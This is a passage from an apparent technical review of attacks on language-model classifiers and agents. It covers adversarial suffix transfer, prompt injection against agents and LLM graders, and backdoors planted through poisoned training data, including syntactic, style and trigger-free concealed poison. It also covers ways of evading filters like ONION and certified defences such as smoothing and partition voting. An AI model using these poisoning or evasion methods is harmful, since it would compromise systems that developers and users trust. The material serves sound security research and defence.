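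Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 strings for each of four small chat models. The strings that moved a model's internal state furthest from the pattern associated with refusal transferred best. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a string designed for one would work on the other. Strings also transferred better from a model with stronger safety training to one with weaker training than the other way round, much as attacks designed on BERT had worked better on LSTMs than the reverse. This asymmetry disadvantages an attacker whose surrogate is a small open model and whose target is a well-defended commercial one.

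The most recent test used agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) hid instructions in material that an agent would read during its task. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, strings optimized with gradients succeeded 24.1% of the time. Plain-language instructions, which another language model wrote and revised after each try without using gradients, succeeded 45.2% of the time. Attacks designed on the small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, but revising the instructions by querying GPT-5 itself worked about 5% of the time.

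## Planting a trigger through the training set, 2017 to 2026

An attacker who can add training examples can choose a trigger and train the model to respond to it, instead of having to search for a universal trigger. Researchers have used nonsense words, sentence structures, writing styles and ordinary names as triggers. In some attacks, the poisoned examples don't contain the trigger.

### Inserting a word and changing the label

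The method came from image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers people who pay someone else to train a network. The trainer can return a network that does very well on the customer's own test images but fails on inputs the trainer has chosen. Gu and colleagues first demonstrated this with a classifier of handwritten digits. In the same year, Chen and colleagues showed with 50 poisoned photographs that an attacker doesn't need to control the training process.

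To poison a sentiment classifier, the attacker takes some negative film reviews, inserts the trigger into each and changes their labels to positive. The victim trains on them along with the clean reviews. The rest of each poisoned review still reads as negative, so the model can fit the label most easily by relying on the trigger. If the trigger is rare, few or no clean reviews contradict what the model learns about it, and accuracy on clean reviews hardly changes.

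*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) credits the first study of backdoors in text to Dai and others, who attacked an LSTM in 2019 by inserting a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film into reviews. A year later, Kurita and others attacked BERT by inserting two-letter nonsense tokens. When Qi and colleagues ran both attacks on BERT, each succeeded 100% of the time on all three datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points.

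The poison share in those tests was 20%, or 1,384 of the 6,920 training examples for the film reviews. Qi and colleagues chose the share that gave the highest success without lowering clean accuracy by more than two points, so the results don't show how little poison would have been enough. Researchers still use high shares when they need a reliable backdoor to test a defence on. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) adds triggers to 10% of the examples outside the target class and relabels them.

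### Deleting words that do not fit

A nonsense token in the middle of a review stands out. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a filter that looks for such words before a text reaches the classifier. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text: fluent text has a low perplexity and garbled text a high one. ONION has GPT-2 compute the perplexity of the whole text, then deletes each word in turn and gives it a suspicion score,

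f_i = p_0 − p_i,

where p_0 is the perplexity of the full text and p_i the perplexity without word i. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on ordinary texts.

Suppose a review has a perplexity of 400. Deleting the nonsense token lowers it to 150, for a score of 250, while deleting an ordinary adjective lowers it to 390, for a score of 10. With a threshold of 50, ONION removes the token and keeps the adjective, so the classifier never receives the trigger. ONION doesn't need the training set or the model's parameters, so someone who has downloaded a finished model can use it.

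Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks that insert words or sentences. It lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one test, which used rare words in film reviews to trigger a backdoor in BERT, the success rate fell from 100% to 38%. ONION missed the trigger in 222 of the 912 poisoned reviews, and the backdoor worked on all of them. BERT still classified 18% of the other 690 as positive after ONION removed the trigger, though it would probably have got some of those wrong anyway. ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, but this made little difference to accuracy.

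An attacker can get past ONION and still use inserted words. According to *BadPre* (2021), putting two trigger words side by side often works, because ONION tends to remove only one of them. Deleting either word leaves the other, so the text probably stays almost as hard to predict. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend a classifier of long film reviews. One odd word presumably has little effect on the perplexity of a long text. ONION is also slow on long reviews, because GPT-2 has to process the review again for every word.

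### Triggers made of sentence structure

ONION deletes words, so it cannot remove a trigger that is not a word. In *Hidden Killer*, the trigger is a sentence structure in which a subordinate clause is followed by a comma, a subject and a verb. A paraphrasing model rewrites sentences to fit this structure. For example, it turned a remark that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The attacker rewrites some of the training reviews this way and changes their labels. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker rewrites the input text in the same way.

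The paraphrasing model can produce 20 structures, and the attacker picks the one that is rarest in the training data. Qi and colleagues tested this rule with six structures on film reviews. The most common one occurred in 32% of the clean reviews and gave a success rate of 88.9%. The rarest occurred in 0.01% and gave a success rate of 96.9%, with higher accuracy on clean reviews. When the structure is common, many clean negative reviews have it too, which weakens its link with the positive label.

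The table gives success rates against BERT, with and without ONION, at a poison share of 20%:

| Texts | Rare words | with ONION | Fixed sentence | with ONION | Sentence structure | with ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 40.3% | 100% | 81.3% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Offensive posts | 100% | 52.7% | 100% | 58.7% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| News topics | 100% | 52.3% | 100% | 36.6% | 99.9% | 97.7% |

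ONION had almost no effect on the structural trigger because, as *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) explains, changes in perplexity no longer reveal the trigger. Stopping the attack requires rewriting the whole sentence. When Qi and colleagues translated every film review into Chinese and back, the structural attack still succeeded 91.6% of the time. Rewriting every review into a very common sentence structure lowered the success rate to 62.0%. But each defence cut BERT's clean accuracy by more than ten points, and Qi and colleagues concede that neither is practical.

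People also had trouble spotting the rewritten sentences. Annotators read 160 ordinary film reviews mixed with 40 poisoned ones and marked those that a machine seemed to have altered. Qi and colleagues gave them a score from 0 to 100 that combined the share of poisoned reviews they marked with the share of marked reviews that were poisoned. The annotators scored 72.5 when the trigger was inserted words, 86.8 when it was an inserted sentence and 9.9 when it was sentence structure.

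However, this test covered only single sentences. Poisoning raised the number of reviews with the chosen structure in the training set from about one to well over a thousand. A developer who counted sentence structures would notice the increase at once, even if each sentence looked fine. The structure is also ordinary English, so a reviewer who begins with "if" or "when" could set off the backdoor by accident.

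*Turn the Combination Lock* (2021) replaces several words with substitutes and uses the combination of substitutes as the trigger. It reports success rates of nearly 100%, and existing defences and human readers rarely detected the trigger.

### Writing styles and correct labels

A writing style can also be a trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes StyleBkd, an attack that uses a style-transfer model to make texts sound like the Bible or poetry and succeeds more than 90% of the time. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) argues that structure and style are still weaker triggers than words. The high success rates above don't show this weakness because the attacker could poison a fifth of the data and mislabel all of it.

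In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) removed both advantages by using clean-label poison and limiting it to 1% of the training set, or 69 film reviews. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite reviews in a chosen style to make them mildly positive, then labelled them positive. To use the backdoor, the attacker has GPT-3.5 rewrite a text in the same style but with a negative verdict, and the classifier should label it positive.

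Correct labels make the trigger harder to plant because the model can fit them from the review's content and has little reason to rely on the style. Wencong You and colleagues therefore also tried training a classifier on clean data and using as poison the rewritten reviews that it considered least likely to be positive. The content of those reviews alone does not lead the model to the right label, so the model has more reason to learn from the style. This selection requires a guess about the type of model the victim uses.

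They attacked RoBERTa with their own poison and with four older kinds:

| Trigger | Success, no selection | Success, selected poison | Selected poison, with ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 6.9% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Fixed phrase | 19.2% | 86.1% | 76.5% |
| Sentence structure | 26.6% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| Biblical style, style-transfer model | 19.1% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Biblical style, GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 96.7% | 97.6% |

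The rare word had worked every time when falsely labeled poison made up 20% of the training set, but here it achieved almost nothing, since even the unpoisoned classifier gets about 7% of ordinary reviews wrong. GPT-3.5's Biblical style worked nearly every time, and the ONION defense did not help. You et al. paid about $56 to have GPT-3.5 rewrite 10,413 reviews in each of 14 styles, or about three cents for 69 reviews.

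Not every style works this well. Without selection, GPT-3.5's imitation of tweets succeeded as a trigger only 26.1% of the time. You et al. point out that a style has to differ from the clean data to be a good trigger, but this difference also makes it easier to spot as an outlier. On texts that GPT-3 had written, GPT-3.5's default style succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 99% for the Biblical style.

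The labels did look correct. Five graduate students judged 100 texts of each kind, and their majority verdict matched the label for 98 of GPT-3.5's Biblical texts and 97 of the original reviews, compared with only 80 of the structural paraphrases and 78 of the style-transfer model's Biblical texts. But the labels of the texts selected as poison may look correct less often than these figures suggest, because the selection favours texts that are hard for a classifier to recognise as positive.

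The success rates on abusive posts may overstate the effect of the poison. The Biblical style reached 99.9% there, but rewriting an insult in Biblical English can remove the swear words that the classifier depends on. You et al. acknowledge that such rephrasing can evade the classifier by itself.

You and colleagues found that the most effective of the older defences they tested was one that groups training examples by the model's internal representation of them and removes the outliers. It cut the attack's success rate with the Biblical style from 99.9% to 17.6% on news topics and from 96.7% to 55.5% on film reviews, but had no effect on two collections of abusive text. For a developer who has already discovered the attack and identified the style, they propose adding texts in that style with the opposite label and retraining. With four such texts for every five poisoned ones, the success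 rate fell to 50.7% on film reviews and 4.8% on one collection of abusive posts.

### Poison that never mentions the trigger

In all of these attacks the poisoned examples contain the trigger, so a developer who identifies the trigger can search for it and delete those examples. To defeat this search, Wallace and colleagues created poisoned examples that share no token with the trigger. They chose the words by calculating how training on them would change the victim model's predictions.

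The victim trains on the clean and the poisoned data together and ends up with the parameters

θ* = argmin_θ L_train(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ),

where L_train is the usual training loss. The attacker writes a second set of examples, D_adv, to measure success. For the James Bond trigger these were 50 negative sentences that mention the film, each with the label "positive". The loss on them, L_adv, is low when the model gives the wrong answers that the attacker wants. The attacker therefore looks for the poison that minimises

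L_adv(D_adv; θ*), where θ* depends on D_poison.

This is a problem with two levels, because the attacker's loss depends on the outcome of the victim's own minimisation. Evaluating a single candidate exactly would mean training a whole model on it. Biggio and colleagues had faced the same problem with support vector machines and used the conditions that a trained SVM satisfies. Wallace and colleagues replaced the victim's training with a single step of gradient descent:

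θ′ = θ − η ∇_θ L_train(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. They then used L_adv(D_adv; θ′) as an estimate of the loss after full training.

The attacker now needs to know how this estimate changes when a word of the poison changes. Let e be the embedding of one poisoned token. It affects L_adv only through θ′, and it affects θ′ only through the poison's own contribution to the training gradient. By the chain rule,

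∇_e L_adv(D_adv; θ′) = −η ∇_e [ g · ∇_θ L_train(D_poison; θ) ],

where g is the gradient of L_adv with respect to the parameters at θ′, held constant while we differentiate the bracket. Since the bracket already contains a gradient, the result is a second-order gradient. The dot product in the bracket is large when training on the poison would move the parameters in much the same direction as training on the attacker's sentences about the film. The search therefore favours examples that have the same effect as those sentences but don't mention the film.

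A poisoned text can change a classifier's score for another text without sharing any words with it, if their embeddings are similar. Suppose a very simple classifier scores a text as w · v, where v is the average embedding of the text's words and a positive score means a positive review. Training on a poisoned text with embedding v_p and the label "positive" adds a small multiple of v_p to w, say 0.1 v_p. The score of any other text then changes by 0.1 (v_p · v). If a sentence about the film has the embedding (1, 2), a poisoned text at (2, 1) raises its score by 0.4, and one at (2, −1) leaves it unchanged.

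Words can't change gradually, so the attacker replaces one token at a time. The search starts with a sentence from D_adv that contains the trigger and has the false label. To replace a token, the attacker ranks the vocabulary with the dot-product rule used for universal triggers, but with the second-order gradient. The attacker then calculates L_adv for each of the 50 best candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The attacker repeats this until they have replaced every token of the trigger. Each poisoned example starts from a different sentence, so the examples vary.

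The calculation unrealistically assumes that the attacker knows the victim's parameters θ and the order of the victim's training data. Wallace and colleagues accounted for the unknown order by placing the poison in many random batches of training examples and averaging the gradients. They used an ensemble of their own unpoisoned models in place of the victim's parameters, trained from different random seeds and stopped at different points, because attacks designed on several surrogates tend to transfer better. They tested the finished poison on newly trained models with different seeds.

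### What the concealed poison achieved

Wallace and colleagues tried the attack on three tasks. The last two columns compare poison that contains the trigger with poison that doesn't.

| Task | Planted behaviour | Clean training data | Test | Poison with the trigger | Poison without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (RoBERTa) | A James Bond title makes reviews positive | 67,439 examples | 100 sentences | 100% with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples |
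| Text generation | "Apple iPhone" leads to negative text | About 50,000 comments | 100 generated texts | Takes effect from about 50 examples | Nearly 20% with 150 |
| German–English translation | "Iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee" | 160,239 sentence pairs | 36 sentences | 100% with more than 30 | Over 40% with up to 150 |

The sentiment attacks barely affected clean accuracy. The 50 examples are 0.07% of the 67,439 in the training set, far below the shares in the other attacks on film reviews, but about 0.7% of the full sentences, because most of the training examples are fragments of longer sentences. The attack also worked with two other triggers, the name of a conference and a phrase that insults an actor, though its success varied by phrase.

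The test sets are small. A measured rate of 49% on 100 sentences is compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 59%. The translation task's 40% was measured on 36 sentences, so the true rate could be as low as about 25%.

Concealment was also limited in the other two tasks. For translation, Wallace and colleagues allowed the word "coffee" in the poison and excluded only "iced" and "hot". They also repeated examples to reach 150, so removing duplicates would leave fewer. For the language model, they replaced the iPhone's name with that of a made-up product, but the examples were still complaints about phones. A search for negative comments about phones would therefore find them, although a search for the exact trigger would not.

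The sentiment examples are garbled and labeled "positive" even though they keep some of their original complaints, so the poison isn't clean-label either. The attacker has to control the labels or rely on nobody checking them.

Wallace and colleagues tested transfer only between models with the same architecture but different parameters. They argue that an attacker can probably guess the architecture, since the Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, is standard for translation. That is a fair assumption about the type of network, but the attacker may still guess its size or tokeniser wrongly. Yuan and colleagues found that, for altered texts, a different tokenisation reduced transfer more than anything else they changed, and it might also reduce the transfer of concealed poison.

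### Finding the concealed examples

A developer who suspects nothing can limit the damage by training for less time. During training, accuracy on ordinary reviews rises quickly and levels off, while the attack's success rises more slowly. Stopping early therefore lowers accuracy somewhat but lowers the attack's success more. However, the developer can't measure the success of an unknown attack, so doesn't know when to stop. Wallace and colleagues plotted this curve only for poison that contains the trigger, so it is less certain how much early stopping helps against poison that conceals it.

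If the developer knows that the data contains poison, perplexity can help to find it, since many of the concealed examples are not fluent English. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-2 to rank 6,970 training sentences, 50 of them poisoned, from least to most fluent. Someone who checked the first 622 would find 18 of the poisoned sentences, about four times as many as random checking would find, but would miss the other 32. Film reviews contain plenty of clumsy or complicated sentences that also rank near the top.

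A developer who also knows the trigger can do better by measuring how close the model's internal representation of each training sentence is to that of a misclassified text containing the trigger. Checking the closest sentences first finds 42 of the 50 poisoned sentences after 1,555 sentences (22% of the list), or about 37 read for each one found. The method is only partly effective because, before the model has trained on the poison, many poisoned examples are further from the trigger texts than ordinary reviews are. The simple classifier above, in which similarity of embeddings explains everything, therefore does not fully describe what happens in RoBERTa.

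### The same idea in pretraining

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied concealed poison to pretraining defensively, to let the owner of a dataset find out whether somebody has trained a language model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a random response of up to ten tokens. The owner then adds poisoned texts that should teach the model to give the response when it receives the prompt, without putting either the prompt or the response in the dataset.

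Their objective makes explicit what was hidden in the bracket of the earlier derivation. They look for a poisoned text x_p that maximises

cos( ∇_θ L(secret), ∇_θ L(x_p) ),

the cosine similarity between two gradients. L(secret) is the model's loss on the secret response given the secret prompt, and L(x_p) is its ordinary pretraining loss on the poisoned text. If the similarity is high, a training step on the poison moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as a step on the secret itself would.

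They also search by giving each position in the text adjustable probabilities over the whole vocabulary, instead of swapping one token at a time, and feeding the model a weighted mixture of embeddings. Because the probabilities can change gradually, ordinary gradient methods can improve all positions at once. At the end, the owner draws actual tokens from the probabilities.

To do this, the owner needs a clean model trained in a similar way to the suspect's, and must know the suspect's tokeniser and architecture. To check for the secret, the owner must see the most likely next tokens, which some commercial services reveal. The clean model's exact size matters less. Poison made with a 1.4-billion-parameter model worked on a 135-million-parameter model, and worked better than poison made with a model of the smaller size.

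Bouaziz and colleagues trained models from scratch on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens came from poison. They counted a response token as a hit if it was among the model's most likely predictions, for example the top 20. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that had never trained on the poison would have a chance of 20/49,136, or about 1 in 2,500, of getting a hit on a random token. The chance of hitting all four of four one-token responses is

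(20/49,136)^4 ≈ 3 × 10^−14.

For a model with 360 million parameters and a poison share of 0.003%, the reported probabilities were as low as 10^−14, so the model had evidently learned the secrets. A simpler attack that scattered pairs of prompt and response tokens through random text got no lower than 10^−4. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four responses of five tokens each, the probability was about 10^−55. Performance on standard benchmarks did not noticeably change.

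These tiny probabilities are strong evidence that a model was trained on the data, but they do not measure how often an attack succeeds, because a response token ranked fifteenth counts as a hit even though the model would seldom produce it. The secrets were meaningless strings, so the experiments do not show whether poison this well hidden could make a pretrained model repeat a falsehood or behave harmfully. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether a model still predicts the secrets after post-training, or whether the poison works with a different tokeniser.

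The poisoned texts are also easy to filter out. They contain no trace of the secret, but they read like random strings of words, and a standard quality filter for training data classified all of them as low quality.

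## Proofs that a limited attacker must fail, 2019 to 2026

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one, as ONION did against the structural trigger. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit, known or new, can change the model's prediction on a particular input. The limit may be a list of permitted synonyms or a maximum number of poisoned training examples. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and that have a certificate.

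If the best known attack lowers accuracy to 75%, a better one might lower it further. A certified accuracy of 74% means that no attack within the limit can lower accuracy below 74%.

### Bounding all synonyms at once

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words. They took these substitutes from the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, and dropped any that made the original sentence much less likely according to a language model. The median review still had 10^31 permitted versions, too many to check one by one.

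Giving each word and its synonyms the same embedding would ensure that swapping them changes nothing, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because synonyms have synonyms of their own. When Jia and colleagues followed these links, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They used interval bounds instead. For each number in a word's embedding, the method records the lowest and highest value among the word and its substitutes. It then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each later calculation in the network could produce, up to the final score. If the worst-case score still gives the correct class, the method certifies the review.

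Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, a and b, and a word and its two substitutes were at (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Let the score be 2a − b, with a positive score meaning a positive review. The three words score 1, 1 and 4, so no swap changes the prediction. But the method keeps only the ranges of a and b, which both run from 1 to 3. Its lower bound is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, the score at (1, 3), where there is no word, so it can't certify the review.

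Each layer can widen the intervals further, and the method certified almost nothing for networks with ordinary training. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to minimise

(1 − κ) L + κ L_worst,

where L is the usual loss, L_worst is the upper bound on the loss under any permitted substitution, and κ sets the balance between them. Their best network for film reviews had a certified accuracy of 74.2%, and the genetic search lowered its accuracy to 75.0%, so the bound was nearly exact. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data instead gave 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified. The price of the certificates was a drop in clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. On SNLI sentence pairs, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%.

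*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied interval bounds to single-character changes as well as synonym substitutions. Interval bounds don't extend easily to large networks. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too loose to be useful on BERT.

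### Voting over random rewordings

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. Its method, random smoothing, makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from a set of related words, and returns the class the classifier predicts for the most copies. The certificate applies to this vote, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use the vote instead of the original classifier.

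Suppose the attacker replaces "film" with "movie". Each word has its own set of 100 related words, and if the two sets have 95 words in common, the random copies of the altered text follow the same pattern as copies of the original 95% of the time. This overlap, q, is 0.95. When the attacker swaps several words, the overlaps multiply, so the share of votes for any class can change by at most

d = 1 − q₁q₂…qₙ.

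At worst, the leading class loses d and the runner-up gains d, so the text gets a certificate if the lead is greater than 2d. With 90% of the votes for one class and 10% for the other, the lead is 0.8. If each swapped word has an overlap of 0.95, 2d is 0.74 for nine swaps, which is small enough for a certificate, but just over 0.80 for ten, which is too large. Longer texts can still get certificates because some swaps add nothing to d. If a word belongs to a small enough cluster of linked synonyms, every word in the cluster has the same set, and q is 1.

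Larger sets increase the overlap but make the copies harder to classify. Ye and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on film reviews. With sets of up to 20 words, its clean accuracy was 88.5% and its certified accuracy was 65.6%. With up to 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with up to 1,000 they were 67.5% and 65.1%.

Smoothing also worked on BERT, with a certified accuracy of 87.4% on film reviews. Without smoothing, BERT had a clean accuracy of 91%, which TextFooler reduced to 20.1%. Since certified accuracy counts only correct answers, smoothing lowered BERT's clean accuracy by at most about four points. The 2022 comparison found a much larger drop with the same method, from 96% to 82%. Certificates were rarer on Amazon reviews, where smoothing certified 24.9% and interval bounds certified 14.0%.

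Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own set of synonyms. Jia and colleagues' interval-bound method certified 74.2% of film reviews in their own paper but 79.7% in tests by Ye and colleagues.

### Allowing any words, but only a few

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) drops the synonym list and lets the attacker insert, delete or replace any words, up to a set number of edits. The defender makes each random copy by deleting most of the text, then classifies what is left.

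If the defender deletes 90% of the words from each copy, a replaced word survives in 10% of the copies, and at least one of r replaced words survives in a fraction 1 − 0.9^r of them. Suppose 95% of the copies of the original text get the right label. Replacing five words affects 41% of the copies, so at least 54% still get the right label, which is a majority. Replacing six affects 47% and guarantees the right label for only 48%, so the certificate covers five words. It would cover at most six even if every copy of the original text got the right label.

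Huang and colleagues therefore delete more from longer texts. In one version, the defender keeps about 23 words of a typical or long film review, so 95% of a 460-word review is deleted. A unanimous vote would then certify the prediction against 13 replaced words. A second version tunes the number of words kept for each range of lengths. Both use RoBERTa and need 5,000 runs of the classifier per text. The certificates rest on random samples, so they hold with 95% confidence.

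| Method | Model | Texts | Clean accuracy without certificates | Clean accuracy with certificates | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Small convolutional network | Long film reviews | 89% | 81% | Any listed synonyms, for 74.2% of reviews |
| Synonym smoothing | BERT | Long film reviews | 91% | At least 87.4% | Any listed synonyms, for 87.4% of reviews |
| Deletion smoothing | RoBERTa | Long film reviews | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.9 edited words on average |
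| Deletion smoothing | RoBERTa | Business reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 57.0% | 1.0 edited word on average |
| Deletion smoothing, tuned | RoBERTa | Spam and legitimate email | 98.0% | 96.9% | 12.4 edited words on average |

Huang and colleagues report that the median number of altered texts their guarantees cover is up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods. The gain is smaller when counted in words, because each extra word multiplies the number of possible texts. On email, the average guarantee rose from about 5 edited words to 12.

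*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5 using only queries. Its guarantees covered an average of 1.6 replaced words in short film reviews, 3.5 in news and 1.2 in mathematical word problems. These guarantees are limited because a language model first shortens each text to its most important words, and only changes to the shortened text are covered. An attacker who edits the full text could affect which words the model keeps. The calculation also assumes that the prediction on a random copy is roughly independent of whether the copy retains any of the words under attack. This assumption is likely to fail because an attacker would choose the words that the prediction depends on most.

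### What a synonym list or an edit limit leaves out

All of these proofs rely on a predefined set of permitted changes. A list of one-for-one synonyms does not cover most paraphrases, which change the number and order of the words. It also does not cover the distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to paragraphs, or a word spelled with a lookalike Cyrillic letter.

Extending the proofs to paraphrase is difficult. Interval bounds require a list of the words that can appear at each position, and a paraphrase has no fixed positions. Smoothing works only if random copies of the original and the altered text often match, and a thorough paraphrase may share few words with the original. Deletion smoothing covers inserted words, but adding a ten-word sentence goes well beyond the average guarantee for film reviews.

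With a larger edit limit, a certificate can also guarantee a wrong answer. Inserting "not" is a single edit, and it can reverse the meaning of a short review. A certificate that covers any single edit then guarantees the same verdict on both versions, so at least one verdict is wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

### Splitting the training data

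For poisoning, the proofs limit how many training examples the attacker can add or remove. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into shards, train one model on each and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a shard based only on the example's content, so inserting a poisoned example cannot move any other example and affects only one model. They also fix the order of the data and the random seeds so that the other models come out exactly as before.

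The proof assumes the worst, that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of its model. The most damaging use of that control is to move the model's vote from the leading class to the runner-up. The leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. If the votes are n₁ and n₂, then after p poisoned examples the leader is still ahead or level as long as

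n₁ − p ≥ n₂ + p, or p ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

If 50 shards vote 38 to 12, the lead is 26 and p can be as large as 13. Thirteen poisoned examples could produce a 25–25 tie, so the vote withstands 13 if ties go to the original answer and 12 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different shard. The same vote therefore withstands only six altered examples.

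The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to use this result. If the training set already contains 12 poisoned examples and the vote is 38 to 12, the model would have given the same answer without those examples. This also works for texts that contain a trigger, since each gets its own vote and certificate. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the protection against backdoors assumes that the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training data.

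The number of examples that the vote can withstand is at most half the number of models, so stronger guarantees need more shards. But each model then has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi tested this on images:

| Images | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood, median image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
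| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn the digits from 20 images. For the photographs, going from 50 shards to 250 weakened the models so much that the guarantee shrank. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can beat partition voting by more than a constant factor, if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as little data as possible.

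### Withstanding 250 poisoned documents

A developer would need a lead of 100 votes to withstand the 50 poisoned examples in the James Bond attack, and so at least 100 models, each trained on about 670 of the 67,439 excerpts. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models of several sizes with about 250 documents. To guarantee an answer against 250 documents, a developer would need a lead of about 500 votes, and so about 500 separately trained models even if they all agreed. If 80% of the models gave one answer and 20% another, the developer would need more than 830 models.

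This is impractical for pretraining, because each of 500 models would learn from only 0.2% of the text, and all 500 would have to run for every answer. Fine-tuning takes much less compute. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the vote produce a different valid tool call.

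Running all 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, against 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running them in parallel would remove the delay. More seriously, all 500 started from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote, and the certificate does not cover it.

Longer answers are harder to certify because changing one token can change all the tokens after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish a guarantee that the answer stays exactly the same from a guarantee that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer. They tested both by training 20 copies of another one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-1B, on human preferences between answers. With five examples added or removed, the basic vote guaranteed an unchanged first token for 70.2% of prompts. It guaranteed that the attacker could not force the first token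 of a specified harmful answer for 99.1%. The part of the answer guaranteed to stay the same averaged 6.1 tokens with one changed example and half a token with nine.

Voting also helped against attacks much larger than it can provably withstand. With 20 models, no certificate can cover more than about ten poisoned examples. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make OLMo-1B insert content about Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote.

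## Adversarial text against large language models that grade and answer, 2023 to 2026

Companies once had to train separate classifiers to sort reviews, filter spam and mark essays. They can now use one large language model for all three and describe each task in a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt usually combines the developer's instructions with outside material, such as a student's essay or a web page. An attacker who writes the essay controls only that part of the prompt, but the model processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow instructions hidden in the essay. This is called prompt injection.

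### Deciding whether an attack worked

Certificates for classifiers rely on a fixed set of possible outputs and a limit on the attacker's changes, and open-ended text often has neither. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes attacks on large language models harder to define, evaluate and defend against. A spam filter that accepts spam has clearly made an error, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. A word-replacement attack has to keep the meaning of the original text, but an attacker who wants a harmful answer has no original text to preserve and can use almost any prompt. Researchers then need another way to exclude trivial attacks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence the attacker supplied.

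Researchers usually have another language model judge whether the answers are harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a similar model may score almost perfectly because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes. Developers also update commercial models without announcing it, so someone who repeats a test may be testing a different system.

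Attacks are easier to evaluate when they have a clear goal. If a prompt injection is supposed to make an agent send an email, a researcher can check whether the agent sent it. Attacks on graders and on systems that answer factual questions also have clear goals, because a grade is a number and a factual question has a known answer.

### Phrases that raise a grade

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that raise the grade of almost any text when added to the end. They tested both scoring, where the model gives each text a mark from 1 to 5, and comparison, where it picks the better of two texts and each text's result is its average probability of winning.

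The mark can be a fraction if the model's probabilities are available:

mark = Σ k P(k | x),

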